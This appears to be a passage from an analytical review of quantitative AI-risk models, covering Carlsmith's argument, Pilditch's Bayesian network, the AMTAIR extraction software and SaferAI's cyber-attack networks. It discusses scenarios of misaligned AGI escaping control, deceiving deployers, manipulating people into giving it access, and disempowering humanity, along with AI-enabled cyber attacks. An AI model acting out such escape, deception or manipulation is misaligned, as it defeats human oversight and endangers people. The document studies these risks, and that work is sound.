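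When catastrophe requires every failure, as in ASI-PATH, its probability can't exceed that of the least likely failure. If survival instead requires every success, the probability of catastrophe is at least the chance that the least likely success doesn't happen. In the second row, each success has an overall probability of 40 percent, so the probability of catastrophe is at least 60 percent, however the successes are related. Solving one problem in this structure is only a partial defeater because the other can still cause a catastrophe. In both structures, every route to catastrophe requires advanced AI, so the probability of catastrophe can't exceed the probability that advanced AI arrives.

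Cappelen and colleagues' four defeaters have the same structure as the first row. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their analysis, Grossi (2025) argues that the relationships between these layers of protection make the probability of doom higher than it first appears, at least for someone with no reason to favour one estimate over another. A weakness shared by the layers would also raise this probability.

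### What "alignment is hard" leaves open

Research fellows at PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation, discussed the Analytica model at a workshop and concluded that premise 3 combines several quite different scenarios. They took "alignment is hard" to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned and that any particular system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Other systems might still be aligned. For example, careful developers might lead the field with safe systems while reckless competitors deployed dangerous ones.

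Anyone estimating premise 4 then has to consider several possible worlds. In one, people are already using aligned APS systems for defence. In another, earlier accidents have led to strong precautions. A misaligned system might also appear too suddenly for anyone to respond, or progress might be slow but every system still misaligned. The estimator has to average the chance of a trillion dollars of damage over all these worlds, then do the same with the chance of permanent disempowerment for premise 5.

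These averages can hide another shared node. Suppose that when premise 3 is true, there is a 50 percent chance that aligned systems are available to defend people. With defenders, premise 4 has a probability of 40 percent, and premise 5 has a probability of 20 percent if premise 4 is true. Without them, the figures are 90 and 60 percent. The averages are 65 and 40 percent, which match the original estimates, and multiplying them gives 26 percent. But the probability that both premises hold is 8 percent with defenders and 54 percent without them, which averages to 31 percent. The probability that all six premises hold would then be about 6.1 percent.

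A trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence that there were no effective defenders. Someone who allowed for this would give premise 5 a probability of about 48 percent instead of 40. A separate node for defenders would make this update explicit, so nobody would have to do it in their head.

Several participants suggested splitting premise 3 into the chance that someone builds a misaligned APS system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also wanted the model to show whether developers could detect misalignment, since that would affect which systems the developers chose to deploy. The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 seemed artificial to them for some takeovers. An AI system might gain power by entirely legal means, or through quiet manipulation and economic pressure, without first causing that much measurable damage.

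They also had doubts about the first premise. Most forecasts of advanced AI concern either human-level performance on a wide range of tasks or large effects on the economy. An APS system could arrive earlier or later than either milestone, so those forecasts can't be used directly as the premise's 65 percent probability. The order in which the system's three properties emerged would also matter. If AI systems developed strategic awareness before they became good at planning, their clumsy attempts at manipulation might serve as a warning. If advanced capabilities came first, a system might be able to design and release a biological weapon without understanding its own position in the world.

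Such a system would not count as APS, so the six premises don't cover it, which is another omission if the model is supposed to cover every AI catastrophe. Participants also described disasters without power-seeking AI, in which rapid technological or social change got out of control though no single actor intended it.

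## Pilditch's Bayesian network of misaligned AI (2022)

Participants at the PIBBSS workshop wanted Carlsmith's argument to include whether developers could detect a misaligned system. Pilditch's Bayesian network, published in November 2022 in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, already had a node for this. Pilditch built the network for a competition on forecasting AI risk. The post gives every number in the network's tables, so a reader can work through the whole model by hand.

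The author posted under the name TD_Pilditch. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) lists him as Toby D. Pilditch, affiliated with the Transformative Futures Institute, the University of Oxford and University College London. He describes himself as an expert on modelling complex inference problems, not on AI, and he took several inputs from other people's work, including Carlsmith's estimates. All the inputs are assumptions from 2022. Any result not called "published" is a new calculation from those assumptions and does not appear in the post.

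### Five starting conditions

The network estimates the chance that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. Pilditch defines an AGI as any AI capable enough to raise worries about misaligned goals and about escape from human control. Five of the network's nodes have no parents.

| Node | Meaning | Probability by 2070 | Nodes it feeds directly |
|---|---|---|---|
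| Viable design | Someone has a design for an AGI that can plan and has strategic awareness | 65% | Misaligned goals, escape from control, power, building |
| Feasible build | The necessary computing power exists and is affordable | 65% | Building |
| Susceptible system | The setting where people install the AGI gives it a way to cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | Power |
| System blindness | The people installing it do not understand that setting well enough to notice misuse | 40% | Misaligned goals, escape from control |
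| Opacity | They cannot recognise the AGI's dangerous features | 50% | Incentive |

The setting, which might be an army, a company or a laboratory, matters because of what it connects to. An AGI installed in a company could perhaps reach power stations through the company's networks. Pilditch was unsure about the 20 percent. Closer connections between systems could raise it, while early accidents might lower it by leading countries to separate their systems. He recommends more research on this node.

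### Motive, opportunity and means

The middle of the network is structured like a murder case, with misaligned goals as the motive, the ability to escape human control as the opportunity, and enough power to cause an existential catastrophe as the means. Since no AGI exists yet, someone also has to build one, so another node represents whether people have an incentive to build and use it.

In the network, if there is a viable design, the AGI has misaligned goals with probability 80 percent when the people installing it don't understand how the system works, and 60 percent when they do. The probabilities of it escaping control are the same. Power is certain if there is both a viable design and a susceptible system, and impossible otherwise. Building the AGI requires a viable design and a feasible build. If both conditions hold, someone builds it with probability 95 percent if there is an incentive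 and 50 percent if there is not, because curiosity or competition might keep a project going anyway.

In Pilditch's network, a catastrophe requires misaligned goals, escape from control, power and a completed AGI. When all four are present, the probability of catastrophe is 95 percent if people have an incentive to deploy the AGI and 10 percent if they do not. The 10 percent allows for accidents, deception by the AGI and malicious users. The other 30 of the 32 entries in the final table are zero.

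The absence of a viable design is a shared defeater, because design feeds four of the five intermediate nodes and none of the dangerous ones can occur without it. The absence of a susceptible system is another. Susceptibility directly feeds only power, but power affects both the incentive and the catastrophe. Feasibility feeds only the building node, so it isn't a shared node, but a catastrophe is also impossible without it.

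### How recognised danger reduces the incentive

Pilditch started from Carlsmith's estimate and set the probability of an incentive at 80 percent if the AGI's dangerous features are opaque, whether or not those features are present. If people can recognise the features, the probability depends on what they find.

| What people recognise | AGI has enough power for a catastrophe | It does not |
|---|---|---|
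| Misaligned and able to escape control | 1% | 1% |
| Misaligned but controllable | 60% | 70% |
| Not misaligned but able to escape control | 30% | 70% |
| Not misaligned and controllable | 70% | 80% |

He calls these values speculative, and says that this node contains the most uncertainty of all the inferred ones.

Only an AGI that is misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful can cause the catastrophe. The next table shows the remaining steps for such an AGI, assuming that design and hardware are available.

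| | Danger is opaque | Danger is recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People have an incentive | 80% | 1% |
| Someone builds it | 86% | 50% |
| It causes a catastrophe if built | 85% | 12% |
| Someone builds it and it causes a catastrophe | 73% | 6% |

Recognising the danger does much less to stop people from building the AGI than to stop a finished one from causing a catastrophe. With opacity at 50 percent, the last row averages 39.5 percent. The 2070 total for the whole network would be 2.92 percent if opacity were certain and 0.23 percent if people could always recognise the danger. About 85 percent of that smaller total comes from cases in which a catastrophe happens even though nobody has an incentive to deploy the AGI.

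The incentive therefore affects two steps. With a 50 percent chance of opacity in both calculations, the average chance of building an AGI is 68.2 percent, and the average chance that a built AGI causes a catastrophe is 48.4 percent. Multiplying these averages gives about 33 percent instead of 39.5 percent, because it ignores the fact that an AGI that has been built is more likely to be one whose danger nobody recognised.

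The 1 percent entry rests on a strong assumption about coordination, that almost nobody would want an AGI they knew to be misaligned and uncontrollable. Carlsmith, by contrast, thought competition might lead developers to deploy systems they knew were risky. If the entry for a recognised danger were 40 percent, the total would rise to about 2.2 percent.

### Recomputing the 2070 result

With every input at its central value, the network gives a total of 1.58 percent. The calculation can be written as a single chain in which each probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

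| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The system is susceptible | 20% | 20% |
| There is a viable design | 65% | 13% |
| A build is feasible | 65% | 8.45% |
| The AGI is misaligned | 68% | 5.75% |
| It can escape control | 69.4% | 3.99% |
| Someone builds it | 68.2% | 2.72% |
| It causes a catastrophe | 57.9% | 1.58% |

Power has no row because the first two steps guarantee it. The 68 percent for misalignment averages the figures for people who do and do not understand the system. Escape is slightly more likely than that because a misaligned AGI is evidence of system blindness, raising the probability of blindness from 40 to 47 percent. Similarly, the last figure is higher than the 48.4 percent in the previous calculation because the probability that the danger is opaque has risen from 50 to 63 percent by that stage.

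The published figures come from a simulation and differ slightly. The ranges are one standard deviation on either side.

| | Recomputed, 2070 | Published, 2070 | Published, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has built an AGI | 32.2% | 31.55% ± 10.02 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| Catastrophe | 1.58% | 1.68% ± 1.25 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| Catastrophe, if someone has built an AGI | 4.9% | 5.32% ± 3.42 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

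To get the last row, Pilditch sets the building node to true and updates all the others. If somebody has built an AGI, a viable design must exist and a build must have been feasible. Making those two nodes certain raises the recomputed total from 1.58 to 3.7 percent. The total rises further, to 4.9 percent, because people who built an AGI are also more likely to have had an incentive to do so.

This is an observation, not an intervention. An intervention would cut the arrows into the building node and fix it at "built", which would leave a 35 percent chance that no viable design existed and give a result of 2.7 percent. That figure makes no sense here, since nobody can build an AGI without a design.

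Between 2070 and 2100 the published total almost quadruples, because the chance that someone has built an AGI grows by a factor of 1.8 and the chance of catastrophe given AGI grows by a factor of 2.1. Pilditch assumes that the starting probabilities rise steadily, so the product of several of them rises faster than any one alone. One problem he points out is that the network handles each year separately, so it does not distinguish an AGI built in 2069 from one that people have lived with for decades, although the 5.32 percent could mean rather different things in those two cases.

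### What the simulation adds

To represent second-order uncertainty, the simulation runs the network 10,000 times for each year with randomly drawn inputs. Each of the five starting probabilities for 2070 has a standard deviation of 14.16 percentage points, so the draws for viable design mostly fall between about 50 and 80 percent. The uncertain entries in the tables have standard deviations of 5 or 10 points. Entries that follow from logic, such as the zero probability of building an AGI without a design, stay fixed.

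If the draws are independent and centred on the stated values, this randomness should leave the average total at 1.58 percent. Similarly, the mean of Carlsmith's six-premise product doesn't change when the premises are drawn independently with fixed means. The published average is 0.1 percentage points higher. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because an average over 10,000 runs with this spread would usually be off by only about 0.01 points.

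A more likely cause is that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. If the draws for susceptibility come from a bell curve, about 8 percent of them would be negative, and removing or resetting those raises the average. Doing the same to draws above 100 percent lowers the average of inputs close to certainty. This could explain why the published total is slightly higher than the recomputed one, while the published chance of building is slightly lower than its recomputed value.

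The range of ±1.25 points reflects uncertainty about the numbers, using spreads that Pilditch chose. The arrows and the zeros stay the same in all 10,000 runs, so the range leaves out any uncertainty about them.

Pilditch notes that another recent analysis, focused on uncertainty, had produced a very similar estimate. If he meant Bates's 1.6 percent, the agreement means little, because Bates's survey estimate is conditional on people inventing advanced AI. The closest equivalent in Pilditch's network is its 5.32 percent estimate for a world with AGI.

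### The upper bound from three necessary conditions

Every catastrophe in the network needs a viable design, a feasible build and a susceptible system. There are no arrows between these nodes and they have no parents, so the network treats them as independent. The probability that all three hold is

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 8.45%

and the total cannot be higher. Even someone certain that any AGI would be misaligned, uncontrollable and in great demand would have to stay below 8.45 percent unless they changed one of the three inputs. The actual result is less than a fifth of the bound.

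The assumption that design and feasibility are independent is hard to defend. Carlsmith's 65 percent already covers both, because it is his probability that APS systems will be possible and financially feasible by 2070. He cites a model by Ajeya Cotra that puts the probability of "transformative AI" by that date above 65 percent. Pilditch bases feasibility on analyses such as Cotra's and design on analyses such as Carlsmith's, then multiplies the two probabilities. This gives a 42 percent chance of having both a design and the means to build it, although both sources estimate the probability of nearly the same event at 65 percent or more.

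| Design and feasibility | Upper bound | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 65% each | 8.45% | 1.58% |
| Always coincide, 65% | 13% | 2.4% |
| Both certain | 20% | 3.7% |

The middle row uses the forecasts more faithfully. It raises the chance that somebody builds an AGI by 2070 from 32 to about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent that Carlsmith's first two premises imply. The chance of catastrophe given that an AGI exists stays at 4.9 percent, because if one exists, both conditions must hold, however they are related.

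Pilditch used this in an amended version from spring 2023. He wrote that the release and rapid development of GPT models had probably raised several inputs, especially feasibility. To avoid the dispute over dates, he concentrated on the risk given that someone has built an AGI. The last row of the table shows that earlier timelines alone could not raise the total above 3.7 percent, even if AGI were certain to be possible and affordable by 2070.

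Susceptibility has more room to rise. If it were 50 percent, roughly the top of the range he allows for, and design and feasibility stayed at 65 percent each, the total would be 3.9 percent and the bound 21 percent. If every system were susceptible, they would be 7.9 percent and 42 percent. The weakly supported 20 percent estimate for susceptibility lowers the total more than either of the 65 percent figures about timelines. Twenty percent is also the highest total anyone could defend without assuming anything about how the three conditions are related, since a catastrophe can't be more likely than its least likely requirement.

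All these bounds assume that the probability of catastrophe is exactly zero when any of the three conditions is missing. But an AGI might create a route to catastrophe in a setting that looked safe, for example by persuading people to connect it to equipment it could not otherwise reach. At least one condition is missing 91.55 percent of the time, so a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in those cases would add about 0.9 percentage points, raising the upper bound to 9.4 percent and the total from 1.58 to 2.5 percent.

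### Whether ignoring common causes exaggerates the risk

Pilditch argues that forecasters who overlook common causes are likely to be overconfident. He illustrates the point with an anecdote about Abraham Lincoln, who said that a second report adds nothing if it is the same story through another channel.

Lincoln's point is right about evidence. Suppose a claim starts with even odds and each report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability of the claim to 80 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to 94 percent. If the second merely repeats the first, the probability should stay at 80 percent, so someone who treated them as independent would be too sure.

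The conditions for a catastrophe are not reports about it, however. They are events that must all happen, and a common cause makes them more likely to happen together. The network itself shows the difference. By 2070, the overall probabilities are 44.2 percent for misaligned goals, 44.2 percent for escape from control, 13 percent for power, 32.2 percent for building and 65.8 percent for an incentive. If these were independent, an AGI with all four necessary properties would cause a catastrophe 65.9 percent of the time, averaging over whether there is an incentive. The total would be

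0.442 × 0.442 × 0.13 × 0.322 × 0.659 = 0.54%

which is about a third of the correct 1.58 percent. Ignoring the common causes makes the risk look smaller.

Most of the gap comes from counting the chance of a viable design more than once. Each of the first four probabilities already includes the 65 percent chance that a design exists, so multiplying them counts that chance four times and reduces it to 18 percent. Counting it once raises the total by a factor of 3.6.

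System blindness is a shared cause of misaligned goals and escape, but it raises the probability of each only from 60 to 80 percent. Accounting for this shared cause raises the total by a further 2 percent of its value.

The third correction, for the incentive node, instead lowers the total by about 21 percent. People have an incentive 65.8 percent of the time overall, but only 40.5 percent of the time when the AGI is misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful, because they sometimes recognise the danger. The correction includes this dependence and the incentive's effect on both building and deployment. Together, the three corrections multiply the figure calculated by assuming independence by 2.9. The post describes the kind of effect behind the incentive correction, in which a parent node can make one of its effects more likely and another less likely, so that the two partly cancel.

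"Overconfident" could also mean too confident that things will go well. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 99.5 percent chance of avoiding this catastrophe, while the network implies 98.4 percent. In that sense, the claim holds for this network, but it is no reason to think that models that ignore common causes overstate the danger. Pilditch's later report also says that, in experiments, people have both overestimated and underestimated the effect of dependence between pieces of evidence.

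A smaller example in the post seems to show that leaving out a parent node exaggerates a probability. AGI has a 30 percent chance of being feasible and, if feasible, an 80 percent chance of being built, so the overall probability that it is built is 24 percent. Pilditch then adds a node for incentive, with probability 60 percent. A feasible AGI now has a 90 percent chance of being built with an incentive and a 5 percent chance without one, which lowers the overall probability to 16.8 percent. He calls the 24 percent figure an overestimate caused by leaving out the incentive.

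But the two versions assign different probabilities to someone building a feasible AGI. The first uses 80 percent, while the second averages 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56 percent. If the new entries had been 95 and 57.5 percent, they would have averaged 80 percent with the same weights, and the answer would have stayed at 24 percent. A forecaster who adds the node may well reconsider the 80 percent, which is a good reason to add it, but leaving it out does not bias the result in either direction.

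The post also criticises multiplying a chain of probabilities, as Carlsmith did, because this "implies a singular path of cause". The seven-step chain that reproduces the 1.58 percent shows that multiplying works if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The network provides a way to calculate these conditional probabilities. Few people would guess that the chance of escape should be 69.4 percent given that the AGI is misaligned, or that the final step should be 57.9 percent rather than 48.4.

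### Common causes missing from the diagram

The network's remaining independence assumptions can also make the total too low. For example, in the network, misaligned goals and escape from control are independent once the state of the design and of system blindness is known. But an AGI with misaligned goals might have more reason to try to escape, and the same weak testing might miss both problems. If misaligned goals and escape always occurred together, the total would be 2.3 percent.

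Early accidents are a more important omission. Pilditch mentions these "warning shots" when explaining several nodes. They could lead people to separate critical systems, study the places where they install AI, and avoid an AGI that looks dangerous. He also expects better tools for examining AI and testing systems to reduce opacity and system blindness. Yet the diagram has no node for accidents or for the quality of these tools, so susceptibility, system blindness and opacity are independent of one another in the diagram.

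In the extreme case, a world that ignored its warnings would have all three problems at once. Every susceptible system would also be one that people fail to understand, and any AGI they installed there would be opaque to them. With the individual probabilities still at 20, 40 and 50 percent, the total would be 4 percent, two and a half times the original, and the upper bound would remain 8.45 percent. If design and feasibility also always coincided, the bound would rise to 13 percent and the total to about 6.1 percent, with all five starting probabilities unchanged.

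## Networks extracted from texts by language models (AMTAIR, 2025)

Pilditch and the MTAIR team built their networks by hand. Meyer's master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), describes AMTAIR, software that uses language models to do much of this work. It takes a written argument about AI risk and produces a Bayesian network. One motive was speed. The chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* cites estimates that the MTAIR project needed 200 to 400 hours of expert time to formalize a single argument.

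### From a text to an outline

In the first stage, a language model (Meyer used GPT-4 and Claude) reads the text and writes an outline of its causes and effects. The final outcome goes at the top, with its causes indented below it and their causes indented further. The outline uses ArgDown, a plain-text notation for mapping arguments. Meyer uses the indented lines for causes, although in ordinary ArgDown they support or oppose the claim above them. He prompts the model to keep the author's terminology and to present the author's causal picture without improving it. A cause with several effects appears several times in the outline, always under the same name.

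*AMTAIR*, the chapter on the software, illustrates this stage with a short passage. In the passage, developing artificial general intelligence leads to rapid self-improvement, which could produce power-seeking AI, and "without solved alignment" this threatens humanity. The resulting outline is a chain of four nodes: AGI development, an intelligence explosion, power-seeking and existential risk.

The outline has no node for alignment, so it doesn't show that solving alignment would block the route in the passage. If alignment had a 60 percent chance of being solved, the passage would imply that this route has at most a 40 percent chance, but the network has no node to which the 60 percent could be assigned.

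### From an outline to probabilities

In the second stage, the software converts the outline into questions about the overall probability of each node and its probability under every combination of its parents' states. It stores a language model's answers in BayesDown, Meyer's extension of ArgDown, and then builds the network.

Many of these questions are redundant, and their answers can contradict one another. Meyer's test example has three nodes, for rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and needs seven probabilities. The software generates 18 questions, because it treats "yes" and "no" separately and includes overall probabilities that the tables already determine. In the published results, the sprinkler has an overall probability of 44.8 percent and wet grass 32.2 percent, but the tables imply 32.2 percent for the sprinkler and 45.3 percent for wet grass. The two figures appear to have been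 swapped. Meyer correctly reports that all the distributions add up to 100 percent, but that check would not reveal this mistake.

When an answer is missing, the software fills it in using maximum entropy, choosing the value that assumes the least. For a yes-or-no node with no other information, that value is 50 percent. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but they can remove a shared defeater from the model. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe has a 95 percent probability if humanity is disempowered and zero otherwise. If the zero were missing and the software put 50 percent in its place, the total probability of catastrophe would rise from about 5 to 52 percent.

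### The network for Carlsmith's argument

AMTAIR's main test used Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The extracted network has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, while Carlsmith's original calculation has six steps. No arrows leave the final outcome, so the 29 arrows start from at most 22 nodes, and at least one node must have arrows to more than one other node.

In his case study, Meyer names only one such node, misaligned power-seeking, which he describes as a hub with several parents and several children. It is a consequence of alignment difficulty and other factors, so it does not itself represent timelines, alignment difficulty or competition. Those appear elsewhere:

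| Condition | Where it appears in the case study |
|---|---|
| Timelines | A node for APS systems, the closest equivalent, although Meyer mentions no node for their arrival date |
| Alignment difficulty | A cluster of related technical factors |
| Competition | Incentives to build APS systems, a parent of the node for deployment decisions |

Any of these conditions that leads to the hub is a shared node, even if it has only one child.

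Meyer also describes several pathways to catastrophe, but in all of them power-seeking reaches a large scale, humanity is then disempowered, and catastrophe follows. In the published tables, disempowerment is certain if power-seeking reaches that scale and impossible if it does not, and catastrophe is impossible without disempowerment. Keeping power-seeking below that scale would therefore block every pathway.

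The network shows influences that a six-step product leaves implicit, such as the effect of incentives on deployment. It also adds assumptions, because it relies on the Markov condition, whereas Carlsmith's estimates are conditional on all the earlier premises. For example, once people know whether power-seeking has reached a large scale, also knowing how difficult alignment is does not change the probability of disempowerment. Here that follows from the 100 and 0 percent entries, but the same kind of assumption could be wrong elsewhere in the network.

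### Which numbers are Carlsmith's

A network with 23 yes-or-no nodes and 29 arrows needs at least 52 probabilities, one for each node and one for each arrow. Carlsmith's main argument supplies six. Even if all six could be used in the network, at least 46 would have to come from definitions, other remarks in his report or the language model.

Meyer says that the model used Carlsmith's explicit estimates where they were available and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. The BayesDown format has no field for recording whether a value was taken from Carlsmith or inferred. The second-stage prompt, as printed, has slots for the questions and the outline but not for the original text, and it includes an instruction to "estimate" probabilities. Readers have to work out where the published figures came from by comparing them with Carlsmith's.

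| Figure in the network | Value | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if humanity is disempowered | 95% | Carlsmith's sixth premise |
| Catastrophe overall | 5% | Carlsmith's total |
| Disempowerment overall | 20.8% | Product of Carlsmith's first three premises |
| Deployment of potentially misaligned AI overall | 70% | Language model |
| Deployment with strong incentives, with and without deception by the AI | 90%, 75% | Language model |
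| Deployment with weak incentives, with and without deception by the AI | 60%, 30% | Language model |

The network mistakenly gives disempowerment a probability of 20.8 percent. That figure covers only the steps before any system has done damage, and Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment is 5.4 percent. With disempowerment at 20.8 percent, the network's tables give a total of 19.8 percent, almost four times the 5 percent printed beside them. Because the total can't exceed the probability of disempowerment, the mistake also raises the upper bound on the total from 5.4 to 20.8 percent.

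Human summaries can also contain errors. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six premises for Carlsmith's argument, with probabilities of 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 percent. Their product is 6.4 percent, but the chapter gives it as about 5 percent. The first premise listed is that people develop transformative AI this century, whereas Carlsmith's is that APS systems become feasible by 2070. The first premise's probability sets an upper bound on the probability that all six hold, which would be 80 percent using the list and 65 percent using Carlsmith's own figure.

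### How Meyer checked the extraction

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer made their own ArgDown and BayesDown versions of two texts without using the software. The texts were Carlsmith's report and a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how current and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk, for instance by intensifying arms races or corrupting political decisions. Meyer describes both readers as experienced in formal logic and argument analysis.

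For the Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paper, AMTAIR (2025) reports that the two readers agreed almost perfectly on the main nodes and their connections, but their probability estimates differed by up to 30 percentage points. They disagreed, for example, on the chance of nuclear conflict if AI compromises political decision-making. Each reader needed four to six hours, while the software processed the paper in under two minutes.

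Agreement between two people suggests that the paper's structure is fairly clear, but it doesn't measure how accurately the software extracts that structure. Meyer says that for Carlsmith's report, the software consistently found the main causal chain and its probabilities fell within the range of the human interpretations. He does not count missing nodes, wrong arrows or wrong probabilities in the chapter. He describes comprehensive benchmarking as future work, and his summary of results is mostly about what such tests "would likely" show.

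He suggests that the software might be useful if it got perhaps 70 to 80 percent of the structure right. That could be enough for a first draft that an expert corrects, but not for calculating an upper bound. In a network with 29 arrows, 80 percent accuracy would leave about six arrows wrong, and a single missing arrow can hide a route that remains open when the supposed defeater holds.

Meyer showed that the software could process a long argument and display an interactive network. Other features were still only planned. The project's *Research Proposal* calls for live forecasting data, and *From Prototype to Platform*, an appendix to the thesis, proposes tools for several people to edit a network together. A section called "Red-Teaming Results" describes adversarial tests that Meyer recommended.

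*AMTAIR*'s example of policy analysis is also only an illustration. In it, requiring safety certification lowers the chance that developers deploy a misaligned AI from 70 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, and total risk falls from about 5 to about 1.2 percent. If total risk is proportional to the chance of deployment, it should fall to between 0.7 and 1.4 percent, so the arithmetic is reasonable. But *AMTAIR* attributes the 70 percent to Carlsmith's original model, whose six premises include no such estimate. The language model apparently supplied the number.

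### One name for two conditions, and two names for one

The software compares names to decide whether two entries in an outline are the same node. If the names match exactly, it merges the entries and keeps only the first description it finds. This discards any different description in the second entry, including evidence that the author meant something else. If the names differ at all, the software creates two nodes. It would therefore separate "Incentives_To_Build" and "Incentives_To_Build_APS", which Meyer uses for what seems to be one condition.

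Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss social media recommender systems several times in slightly different ways, and the two human readers had similar trouble deciding whether these passages described one causal relationship or several.

The problem would be greater in a network that combined several authors, which Meyer hoped to make possible but did not demonstrate. Suppose one author argues that "misaligned AI", meaning AI that disobeys its developers, could seize power. Another argues that "misaligned AI", meaning AI that serves its owners at everyone else's expense, could gradually deprive people of control. Each author gives their condition a 40 percent chance, and the disaster a 50 percent chance if that condition holds, so each route has a probability of 20 percent.

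If the software merges the two conditions, both routes appear to need the same 40 percent event. Aligned AI becomes a shared defeater with a probability of 60 percent, although neither author claimed that both routes depend on a single condition. The merged network also implies that making AI obey its developers would reduce the total to zero, but the second author's 20 percent route would remain open.

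The table gives the results for one node, for two independent nodes, and for two nodes joined by an arrow. With the arrow, the second condition has an 80 percent chance of holding if the first does and a 13.3 percent chance if it doesn't, which keeps its overall probability at 40 percent.

| | One node | Two independent nodes | Two linked nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 40% | 64% | 48% |
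| Total | 30% | 36% | 32% |

The opposite mistake is to create two nodes when both authors mean the same thing. One might write "AGI" and the other "APS systems" for the same kind of AI. The software would then give the answers in the second column, although the correct ones are in the first. The shared defeater would disappear from the diagram, and the routes would look independent. The gap between the two totals would widen with more authors, as in the earlier example of five routes.

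Duplicating a condition within one route lowers the total instead, because the route then has to meet the same condition twice. Pilditch made a version of this mistake by hand when he used separate nodes for a viable design and a feasible build.

A condition can appear in a network under two names without harm if the network connects them correctly. In the Carlsmith network, large-scale power-seeking and disempowerment are practically one condition, but one has a probability of 100 percent if the other occurs and 0 percent if it doesn't, so the calculation counts the condition only once. When two conditions merely overlap, a modeller can keep both nodes and estimate how strongly they are related, as in the table's last column. The modeller has to read both authors' definitions to do this, so an expert should compare the descriptions as well as the names before adding any probabilities.

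### Replies to two objections

In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer considers the objection that automatic extraction will miss subtle or unstated reasoning. His example is a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. The software might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them.

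He replies that the realistic alternative to imperfect extraction is usually no formal model at all, since people rarely take the time to build one. Experts can check the outline before the second stage, and repeated extractions may differ where the original text is ambiguous. This is a good argument for using the software to produce drafts. The argument is weaker for Carlsmith's report, which already contained an explicit calculation and which the MTAIR team had already modeled by hand. The misplaced 20.8 percent also shows that errors can go unnoticed even in a readable format.

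Another objection is that exact probabilities give a false impression of precision about unprecedented events. Meyer answers that the framework can use ranges instead of single numbers, and that sensitivity analysis can show which numbers most affect the result. He argues that experts who call a disaster "highly likely" are already making probability judgements, and that writing down a number lets others challenge it. He also says that a total of 5 percent should be read as conditional on Carlsmith's assumptions.

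The last reply works for Carlsmith's own six-step product. But most of the probabilities in the extracted network are not Carlsmith's, so its total also depends on the language model's guesses. The published excerpts give single values, not ranges. Recording the source of each number would let a reader replace only the guesses with ranges and see how much the total changes.

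## Networks for AI-enabled cyber attacks (2025–2026)

Cyber attacks leave far more evidence than AI takeovers, which have never happened and so can't be used to check Carlsmith's premises. Victims report their losses, police break up criminal groups, and attackers already use AI. Jackson and colleagues cite a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic uncovered in 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself.

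SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led a project to model AI-enabled cyber attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate how AI changes the annual economic damage from nine kinds of attack. They chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, favouring attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help.

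| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion; selling access to company networks |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding online services with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| Leading cyber-capable institutions | Disrupting a small electricity utility; disrupting a large one |
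| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Stealing defence secrets |

### From a scenario to a network

Each scenario has its own Bayesian network, which multiplies four factors to give the expected damage per year: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In the model of ransomware against small firms, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Without useful help from AI, an attempt has a 6.4 percent chance of success and each success does about $0.8 million in damage, so the expected damage is about $102 million a year.

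Murray and colleagues base an attack's chance of success on a series of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In the model, failure at any step is enough to stop the attack, as with the six conditions in ASI-PATH.

Experts estimate how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has. Murray and colleagues say that conditioning on the previous step alone is enough because failure at any step means failure overall. But the calculation is correct only if the steps before that provide no further information about whether the next will succeed, or if the experts assume that all of them have succeeded.

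Suppose half of all targets have weak defences, which let each of three steps succeed 90 percent of the time, and half have strong ones, which let each succeed 10 percent of the time. All three steps succeed in 36.5 percent of attacks. An expert who considers only the previous step would underestimate this at 33.6 percent, because two successes are stronger evidence of weak defences than one. Someone who treated the steps as independent would get 12.5 percent.

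Each network represents AI's hacking ability with two tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Each test is a node whose state is the hardest task an AI can complete. In the small-firm ransomware model, both tests are shared nodes. BountyBench affects five factors, including the number of attackers and how often they attack, and Cybench affects another five, including the damage.

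This matters because a more capable AI can raise several factors at once, and multiplying their averages would then understate the expected damage. The same error understated the total when two of Carlsmith's premises shared a cause. Murray and colleagues avoid it in their main results by fixing the AI's test scores before multiplying.

A user can also enter a range of possible scores. The network would then treat the two tests' scores as independent, because the test nodes have no parents, even though an AI that does well on one test will probably do well on the other. A parent node for general hacking ability could represent that connection.

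### Experts and simulated experts

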